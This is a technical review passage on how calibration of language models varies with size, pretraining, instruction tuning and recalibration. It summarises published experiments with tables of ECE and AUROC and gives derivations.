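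More recent base models have much lower calibration error than those of 2022 and 2023, at least on MMLU. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured their calibration while studying how to treat the space after "Answer:". An evaluator can include the space in the prompt and read the probability of the token "B", or leave it out and read the probability of " B", a different token that includes the space. The table gives ECE in per cent for three model families, using prompts without worked examples. The accuracies are from the second method.

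| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, letter alone | ECE, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The larger model is better calibrated in all three families with the letter alone, but including the space reverses the order for Llama and shrinks the gap for Gemma from 5.2 percentage points to 0.8. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell more from changing the token than from tripling the parameter count. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from larger models handling an awkward format better.

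Several of these values are also about as low as ECE can be expected to go on a test of this size. The share of right answers in a bin varies by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score around 0.7% on average with about 15,000 questions and ten bins. The difference between 0.5% and 1.2% for Llama is therefore weak evidence that the larger model is worse calibrated. It is better evidence that the trend has levelled off, because an 8B model already has almost no room to improve.

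Good calibration still depends on the prompt, even for a current model. Listing the options before the question raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.5% to 2.7%. Having the model reason step by step before choosing raised its ECE to 3.8%, although its accuracy improved. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older model in the same test, scored no better than guessing. Its ECE was 12.0% with the letter alone and 4.1% with the space included, so ECE can fall substantially without any gain in knowledge.

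*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also shows a weak size trend. From the smaller base model to the larger, ECE on MMLU fell from 6.6% to 5.7% for Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and from 4.3% to 4.0% for Qwen3 (4B and 30B), but rose from 6.2% to 10.3% for Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). These values are not comparable with those in the table because they score the probabilities of all four options, not just the top choice. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of only five questions per subject, so the small improvements for Llama and Qwen could easily be noise. The increase for Gemma is less likely to be noise, but it is a single comparison. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise finds no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error when the model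 answers in its own words.

MMLU may make current models look better calibrated than they are elsewhere. Müller and colleagues found substantially higher ECE on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions than on MMLU for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models taken together. On BIG-bench, by contrast, accuracy and ECE were not linked. The difference may arise because the mathematics and science questions require several steps of reasoning, while models other than reasoning models have to choose a letter immediately.

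On MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical test, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured ECEs of 9.5% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The largest model is the best calibrated, but the three come from different families, so the difference may have little to do with size. All three errors are large enough that a bigger model could still improve on them, unlike those of the best small models on MMLU.

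## Free-form answers and long texts from pretrained models

When base models answer in their own words instead of choosing from listed options, larger models are no longer clearly better calibrated than smaller ones. In long texts, calibration is poor at every size and improves only slowly as models get larger.

Free-form answers need a different measure of confidence, because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. For a question *x*, the total for meaning *k* is

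$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

where *z* is a possible reply and *B(z)* is its meaning. The model's answer is the meaning with the largest total, and that total is its *semantic confidence*.

There are too many possible replies to add up, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 replies per question, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.7. For mathematics problems, they compare the final answers as text. For other questions, a separate language model extracts each answer and judges whether two answers agree. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that the grouping can introduce errors. For example, a judge that treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers makes the model look less confident than it is.

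### How calibration can arise from ordinary pretraining

Pretraining minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. It does not directly train the model to match its semantic confidence to its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration can still result, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment.

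Suppose that on some group of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every reply in its top meaning by 6/7, and that of every other reply by 4/3. The top meaning now has 60% of the probability. When the real answer has the top meaning, the loss rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154, and otherwise it falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288. The average change is

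$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023$$

so the adjustment lowers the loss without teaching the model any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this works in both directions. A model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, which raises or lowers the top meaning according to its confidence alone, would reduce the loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. There is no proof of this for real language models, but a related theorem shows that the best-fitting model in one family cannot be improved by adjustments that slightly smaller models can represent. The assumption is also fairly modest, since it does not require training to find the best possible model.

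It remains to show that the adjustment is easy, which is not obvious because a language model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely, it has to change its token probabilities before it has written "Paris". Let *g* be the probability that the reply will end up with the top meaning if the model continues from a given token. In the example, the adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

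$$p(\text{token}) \times (1 - g + 0.643\,g)$$

where 0.643 is the ratio of the new odds (0.6/0.4) to the old odds (0.7/0.3). For the opening token "Rome", *g* is about 0 and the factor is 1. For "Paris", *g* is about 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "The", which gives no hint of the answer, *g* is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Dividing by the average factor, also 0.75, raises "Rome" by 4/3, cuts "Paris" by 6/7 and leaves "The" unchanged.

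The adjustment is therefore simple if the model can predict *g*. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given *g*, a small circuit added to the network can make the adjustment. The model must predict how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token, but it does not need to identify the right answer.

This argument does not require the model to be accurate. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated if it spreads its replies over many different answers, so that its confidence is as low as its accuracy. The argument also suggests why image classifiers behave differently. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, but developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls, even if the loss is rising. This happened with Guo and colleagues' ResNet.

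### Base models from 0.5B to 72B

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. They used grade-school and competition mathematics, trivia, and factual questions from a dataset designed to be hard for GPT-4o. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

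Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Across models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Accuracy is used here as an imperfect proxy for scale because most developers do not publish how much data and computation they used. However, the good calibration of the smallest models is direct evidence that a model does not need to be large to be well calibrated.

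This differs from the multiple-choice results, where the larger base models of 2022 and 2023 were clearly better calibrated. The format may explain part of the difference. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a free-form question, its answers can vary so much that its confidence falls close to zero, but on a four-option question its confidence in the top answer can't fall below 25%. The free-form results also come from newer models, and recent small base models have little calibration error on multiple-choice questions too.

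Base models that reasoned step by step on the mathematics problems did not follow the pattern and were underconfident. Confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer, so 30 of 50 gives 0.6, but on grade-school problems the most common answer was almost always right. This fits the argument, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer in advance. The effect may not be universal, since Müller and colleagues found that semantic calibration persisted on complex reasoning tasks across 20 models, only some of which were base models.

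Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B to 14B a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The models that learned this easily were also well calibrated. The failures were the cases with step-by-step reasoning and the 0.5B model answering in full sentences. Very small models may therefore lose their calibration when the form of the answer makes their answers harder to predict.

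*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that the semantic confidence of base models is miscalibrated and separates right from wrong answers poorly. This appears to conflict with the results above, but "base" in this paper may only mean a model before temperature tuning, in which case there is no conflict. Tuning a single temperature improved both calibration and ranking. Unlike rescaling a finished confidence score, this can change the ranking, because the temperature acts on every token and so changes which answers the model produces.

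So we should not assume that a small pretrained model is poorly calibrated on short factual questions. But good calibration does not make its answers useful. For example, on 1,000 questions, a small model might have a confidence of 0.1 on 800 and 0.6 on the other 200, while a large one has 0.5 on 200 and 0.95 on 800. If both are perfectly calibrated, the small model gets 20% of its answers right and the large one 86%. Even among the small model's 200 most confident answers, 80 are wrong.

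The argument applies only to the model's own distribution, so it requires sampling at a temperature of 1. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions common in human writing.

### Earlier tests of short answers

Two studies from 2023 had already cast doubt on the size trend, using other measures of confidence. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) compared models ranging in size from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA-30B. Its confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a single reply. The table gives results in per cent for five tasks whose answers are a phrase or a sentence. The last two columns show accuracy on the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence scores.

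| Task | ECE, GPT2-XL | ECE, LLaMA-7B | ECE, LLaMA-30B | Confident half right, GPT2-XL | Confident half right, LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4.5 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 6.2 | 46.6 |
| SciQ | 5.9 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 25.8 | 87.4 |
| TriviaQA | 6.3 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 46.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.1 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| WikiQA | 6.3 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 26.4 |

GPT2-XL was better calibrated than LLaMA-30B on every task except TriviaQA. But on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, even GPT2-XL's more confident answers were right only 6% of the time, so it could reach a low ECE just by having low confidence in almost every answer. A user who wanted at least 50% accuracy could keep 44.5% of LLaMA-30B's answers but only 0.1% of GPT2-XL's.

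The two models also come from different families. Within the LLaMA family, the 30B model was better calibrated than the 7B model on three of the five tasks. The confidence score is also a geometric mean of token probabilities, which differs from the probability of the whole answer. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the model produces it 36% of the time, but the geometric mean is 0.6. The loss argument is therefore no reason to expect this score to be calibrated.

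Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, tested only Google's PaLM family. They compared the likelihood of a reply, which is the product of its token probabilities, with *repetition*, the share of ten sampled replies that exactly match the model's most likely reply. The table shows their results on the unambiguous part of Natural Questions. The last column gives the largest share of questions that the model could answer with 80% accuracy, starting with those where it was most confident.

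| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, likelihood (%) | ECE, repetition (%) | AUROC, repetition | Answered at 80% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 16.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 38.8 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 0.84 | 24.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 51.7 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 0.83 | 45.4 |

Whether larger models look better or worse calibrated can depend entirely on the confidence score. In Cole and colleagues' experiments, the ECE of repetition fell by about a third as model size grew, while the ECE of likelihood nearly quadrupled. When the test included ambiguous questions, the ECE of likelihood rose from 12.1% to 31.6%, and that of repetition fell from 14.8% to 12.0%. Cole and colleagues conclude that calibration stayed roughly constant with size while accuracy changed a great deal, which is a fair overall description but does not show these opposite trends.

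Repetition among sampled answers resembles semantic confidence, but its calibration error was substantial. One reason may be that Cole and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most likely answers more frequent than the model's own probabilities imply. Exact matching has the opposite effect, because it counts a differently worded correct answer as a disagreement.

### Claims within a paragraph

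A long text may contain both true and false statements, so a single confidence score for the whole text is of little use. Liu and colleagues instead measured confidence in each claim. They used GPT-3.5 to split each text into claims and find the passage that stated each one, then averaged the token probabilities in that passage. They used GPT-4 to judge whether Wikipedia supported the claim.

Increasing model size helped less here. From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-30B, average ECE fell from 13.6% to 10.9% on the three tasks with phrase-length answers, but rose from 16.7% to 17.9% on the three tasks with several claims per reply. Results varied by task: ECE improved from 14.3% to 10.5% on biographies and worsened from 10.2% to 16.5% on encyclopaedia-style descriptions. Liu and colleagues ran the 30B model with compressed weights to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have affected the comparison.

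### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, avoid judging claims altogether. They compare two averages of −ln *p(y)*, where *p(y)* is the probability the model gives to a text *y*. One average is over texts that the model writes, and the other is over texts that humans write:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}[-\ln p(y)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[-\ln p(y)]$$

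A model's entropy *H* is the log loss it would have if its own probabilities were the true ones. The model is *entropy calibrated* if *H* equals its actual log loss *L*.

If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its entropy is 0.50. If human writers choose the first token 90% of the time, the log loss is 0.36 and the model is underconfident. If they choose it 60% of the time, the log loss is 0.78 and the model is overconfident. This test requires only that average entropy match average log loss, so it is looser than calibration at every level of confidence, but it applies to texts of any length.

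Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, and had them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. As the texts got longer, the log loss per token on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. The models therefore became increasingly underconfident. Texts with very high entropy were incoherent, and those with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data.

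The likely cause is that errors accumulate. In training, a model always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Few errors can accumulate in a short answer, so a model can have poor entropy calibration in long texts and still have good semantic calibration in short ones.

### Why rare tokens make progress slow

To predict how this error should change with scale, Cao and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. It sees *m* training tokens, drawn from a vocabulary in which the *i*-th most common token has probability

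$$p_i = \frac{Z}{i^{\alpha}}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a power law, and a smaller α means that rare tokens make up more of the text. The model writes by drawing tokens in proportion to their training counts. If it ever draws a token that it saw only once in training, it "derails", and its entropy is higher by a constant *C* from then on.

If $K$ tokens appeared exactly once, the chance of derailing at each step is $q = K/m$. When $q$ is small, the chance of having derailed by step $t$ is about $qt$, so the excess entropy at that step is about $qtC$. This excess grows with the length of the text, as in the real models, and is proportional to $q$. How fast it shrinks as the training data grow therefore depends on how fast $q$ falls.

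The expected number of tokens seen exactly once is

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_i m\,p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1} \approx \sum_i m\,p_i\,e^{-m p_i}$$

Replacing the sum by an integral and substituting $u = mZ/i^{\alpha}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[K] \approx \frac{(mZ)^{1/\alpha}}{\alpha}\int_0^\infty u^{-1/\alpha}e^{-u}\,du$$

The integral does not depend on *m*, so $\mathbb{E}[K]$ grows as $m^{1/\alpha}$. Dividing by *m* gives

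$$q \propto m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The token at rank *i* should appear about $mZ/i^{\alpha}$ times, which equals one at rank $(mZ)^{1/\alpha}$. Tokens around that rank appear once in the training set, and their number grows with the rank. When α is close to 1, this number grows almost as fast as the training set, because more data keep bringing in new rare tokens.

A rare word alone does not derail a real model. But Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and facts follow a distribution similar to that of words, so that larger training sets always contain new ones that the model sees only once.

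### Measured exponents

Cao and colleagues fitted how entropy calibration error changes with parameter count in four model families, with sizes from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. A fitted exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means that the error falls faster as models grow.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
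|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, dividing the error by ten requires a scale-up factor *s* with

$$s^{-0.10} = \frac{1}{10} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 10^{1/0.10} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion times as much training data. The exponent of −0.35 for code in the newer families requires a factor of only about 720. Over the range of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5B to 72B, an exponent of −0.13 cuts the error roughly in half, and one of −0.35 cuts it by more than 80%. A small model's entropy calibration is therefore not much worse than a large one's on ordinary prose, but it is considerably worse on code.

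The agreement with the prediction is suggestive, but it rests on only three kinds of text. The derivation also needs α above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary cannot sum to one, so the positive value for Wikipedia is best read as "close to zero". The predicted exponent is for the amount of data, while the fitted ones are for the number of parameters, so they are comparable only if developers increase data and parameters in proportion. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers add a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text, but only Pythia's training details are public.

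Pretraining leaves this error in place even though removing it would lower the loss. Raising the probability of every complete text to the power 1 + *a* and rescaling the results to sum to one would initially change the loss at a rate of *L* − *H* as *a* rose from zero. Because the entropy *H* is above the log loss *L*, this rate is negative, so a small positive *a* would lower the loss. But to apply this change token by token, a model would have to predict how much entropy each possible continuation will contain. That is much harder than predicting a short answer, which may be why training removes miscalibration on short answers but not on long texts.

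In practice, people reduce entropy by lowering the sampling temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, but both methods raise the log loss on human text and make the output less varied. The temperature at which entropy matches the log loss is similar for small and large models, as one would expect if their errors are similar. Cao and colleagues prove that an algorithm could calibrate entropy without raising the loss if it could accurately predict the entropy of future text. The algorithm is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

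## What instruction tuning does to the size trends

Most people use chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This training, called instruction tuning, usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example replies, then to produce replies that earn a reward or that people prefer. Tuning makes most models overconfident, even when the base model was well calibrated. Larger chat models still tend to have lower ECE, but in several recent families this is mainly because they make fewer mistakes, while their confidence stays close to 100%.

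### Why reward favours certainty

Suppose a model answers many similar two-option questions. Option A is right on 60% of them, and the model cannot tell which. As the loss argument for base models implies, pretraining pushes the probability *q* that the model gives to A towards 0.6. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

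$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is to choose A every time, so the probability of A stops reflecting how often A is right.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best compromise multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the answer's average reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model was calibrated and gave A a probability *p*, then *r* is *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B, and the new probability *q* satisfies

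$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}(p) + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.92 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.99. The tuned model is badly overconfident, but its confidence is still in the right order because *q* rises whenever *p* does. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the same reward inflates a larger model's probabilities too, even if they start out better.

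This calculation is simplified, since real training seldom reaches the best compromise. But its main prediction agrees with *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, in which confidence rose and overconfidence worsened during training. All the models it evaluated, from several families and sizes, had ECEs above 30% on competition mathematics.

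Training on human preferences has a similar effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and the loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Even if only 70% of people would choose the preferred reply, the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling after the model's implied probability of that preference passes 70%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls the result preference collapse and argues that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

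Neither mechanism is inevitable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added calibration to the reward, which made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated with almost no change in accuracy. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers have had little incentive to do this because most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

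### The same models before and after tuning

The cleanest way to measure the effect of instruction tuning is to compare a chat model with its own base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for six pairs on MMLU, testing the tuned models with and without the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Average ECE was 6.2% for the base models, 19.3% after tuning and 22.0% with the template added. They report rises of 13.1% and 15.8%, which are percentage points; ECE more than tripled in both cases.

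| Model | ECE, base (%) | ECE, tuned (%) | ECE, tuned with template (%) | Error rate, tuned with template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

Tuning raised ECE in all six pairs, but by less in the larger model of each family. The size trend is therefore clearer in the chat models than in their base models, which barely showed one. The last column suggests that the larger tuned Qwen and Gemma models have lower ECE because they are wrong less often. The tuned models in both families are nearly certain of every answer, so their ECE is close to their error rate. Only the tuned Llama models have an average confidence noticeably below 100%.

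(Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options. A model that put all its probability on one option would then have an ECE of only half its error rate, so the values in the table appear to cover the top choice alone.)

The same limit appears in free-form answers. Among the overconfident models and settings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, accuracy and calibration error had little relation beyond what this limit imposes.

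*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares three 7B and 8B models before and after instruction tuning. On MMLU, tuning barely changed the accuracy of two of them, so changes in accuracy can explain little of the rise in their ECE. Qwen2.5 7B went from 71.8% to 71.7% accuracy while its ECE rose from 4.4% to 21.3%. Mistral 7B went from 59.6% to 59.7% accuracy while its ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.3%. Llama 3.1 8B again had the smallest rise in ECE, from 0.5% to 5.9%. ECE also rose for all three models on grade-school science and commonsense questions, by 0.5 to 11.1 points.

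Instruction tuning can affect a model's confidence even in subjects and languages that the tuning data does not cover. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration worsened in every language tested, including ones unlikely to occur in the tuning data. So the models seem to acquire a general tendency to answer with near-certainty.

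Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's reply or in the user's message and measured P(True). On average, placing it in the model's reply raised confidence by 15.8 percentage points and ECE by 9.8 points. The difference in confidence was smaller in the larger model of each family, falling from 31 to 16 points for Gemma 3 and from 13 to 11 for Llama 3.1. The proprietary model GPT-5.2 showed a difference of about 8 points. Anyone using P(True) with a chat model can reduce the overconfidence by presenting the answer as the user's.

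### Ranking and calibration in 14 chat models

The comparisons above concern calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) also measured error ranking, in 14 chat models. It used five multiple-choice datasets covering science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and two kinds of commonsense reasoning. Each question appeared with two differently worded instructions, for about 600,000 prompts in total. Confidence was the maximum softmax probability at the token where the model gave the letter of its answer.

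Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Across models, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with AUROC but only −0.21 with ECE (*p* = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues conclude that as chat models become more capable, their confidence should rank errors better but not become better calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2 | 0.596 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 0.573 |
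| Llama 2 13B | 46.7 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1 | 0.668 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0 | 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 0.635 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.616 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 |

AUROC rose with size in the Falcon, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. It barely changed in Yi, although accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Mixtral, which combines eight Mistral-type expert networks, was 12 points more accurate than Mistral 7B but had a lower AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same accuracy, but SOLAR's AUROC was 0.16 lower.

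Size correlated less strongly with AUROC than accuracy did. Among the 12 models of known size, the correlation between size and AUROC was 0.58 (*p* = 0.05). Llama 3 8B ranked its errors slightly better than Llama 2 70B, with about the same accuracy and a ninth of the parameters. Newer training can therefore help as much as a large increase in size. These comparisons leave open how much of the link between accuracy and AUROC reflects a real gain in ranking.

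Average AUROC also varied by dataset. It was between 0.67 and 0.72 on four of the five datasets but only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which tests whether models can tell what an ambiguous word refers to and is designed to induce mistakes. The models' mistakes were harder to detect on WinoGrande, even though their accuracy there was not unusually low. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on that dataset.

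The finding on calibration is less certain than the one on ranking. With 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve fairly strongly with accuracy. The models are also not independent, since several share a developer and a training method.

### Newer chat models

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer families do not show the same split. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The table shows the average results on the four classification tasks, where confidence is the model's probability for its chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels.

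| Model | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 18.0 | 16.5 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4 | 25.4 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 17.2 | 0.764 |
| GLM-4 9B | 15.1 | 4.1 | 0.824 |

On average, the larger model in both families had a clearly lower ECE but only a slightly higher AUROC, almost the reverse of what Plaut and colleagues found. The results varied widely between tasks. In both families, AUROC rose with size on the two commonsense tasks but fell on yes-or-no reading questions and on sorting news articles by topic.

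Near-certainty again explains the result. For the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, ECE is within two percentage points of the error rate, so it has to fall when accuracy rises. ECE increased with size only for Qwen3 on news sorting, where the larger model was also less accurate. The older chat models cannot all have been this certain, because their ECE would then have followed their error rate, and its correlation with accuracy would have been close to −1.

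GLM-4 9B is the exception, with an ECE of only 4.1% even though it made more errors than Qwen3 30B. So a fairly small chat model can be well calibrated, which again suggests that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

Broader tests give similarly mixed results. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) evaluated 80 models from 0.6B to 671B parameters on a harder version of MMLU. High accuracy did not guarantee reliable confidence, and even well-calibrated models could be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) had models mark students' answers. Larger models were more accurate on all three datasets, but their calibration improved with only some confidence methods. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compared four confidence methods for reasoning models and found that AUROC generally rose from Qwen3-4B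 to the 120B model GPT OSS. The AUROC of its own method, which uses signs of hedging and checking in the reasoning, rose most steadily, from 0.77 to 0.84.

Plaut and colleagues' finding that greater capability does not remove overconfidence still holds, but the newer evidence does not support their expectation that ranking improves while calibration stays the same.

### Is the information distorted or destroyed?

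Rescaling can undo the damage if tuning only stretches the confidence scale, but not if it scrambles the order.

Kadavath and colleagues tested chat models that they had trained from their own base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This early result suggested that the training had stretched the logits, though Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature cannot repair.

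The formula for *q* above shows how this could happen. With a fairly strong penalty, β = 1/3, a temperature of about 2.5 restores an original probability of 0.6 but turns an original 0.99 into 0.95. With a weak penalty, β = 0.01, restoring 0.6 takes a temperature of about 50, which turns the original 0.99 into 0.88. The probabilities are still in the same order, but undoing the distortion now requires a more flexible function than temperature scaling.

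Later chat models have proved harder to recalibrate. Xiao and colleagues chose four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had become poorly calibrated after preference training. They fitted a temperature on 3,000 questions from three datasets, then tested it on new questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test they had not used for fitting.

| Model | ECE, same datasets (%) | After temperature scaling (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge (%) | After temperature scaling (%) |
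|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 9.9 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error on the original datasets. On ARC-Challenge it worked well for Vicuna but removed only 12% of OLMo's error, so a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not help much on another. Fine-tuning the models on the correct answers to the 3,000 questions worked better, reducing ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5% on the original datasets without lowering accuracy. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, leaving out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model because its calibration was already decent.

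Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that confidence can still rank a model's answers well when the model is severely overconfident. They sorted Qwen3 4B's answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places, yet accuracy rose steadily across those nine, from 65% to 99.7%. Tiny differences in confidence, such as between 0.9996 and 0.99999, still helped identify wrong answers. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals would have removed most of that information, so it is better to keep the log probabilities or logits when ranking a chat model's answers.

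A threshold set by hand is of little use on such a compressed scale. Xie and colleagues had a system look up documents whenever Qwen3 4B had low confidence in its answer to a trivia question. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. But a few labelled answers are enough to choose a workable threshold. Plaut and colleagues used just 20 questions to set each model's threshold for abstaining. They gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. With these thresholds, the score per 100 questions rose from −24 to 10 for Llama 3 8B and from 35 to 47 for Llama 3 70B. Thresholds chosen from ten questions were much worse.

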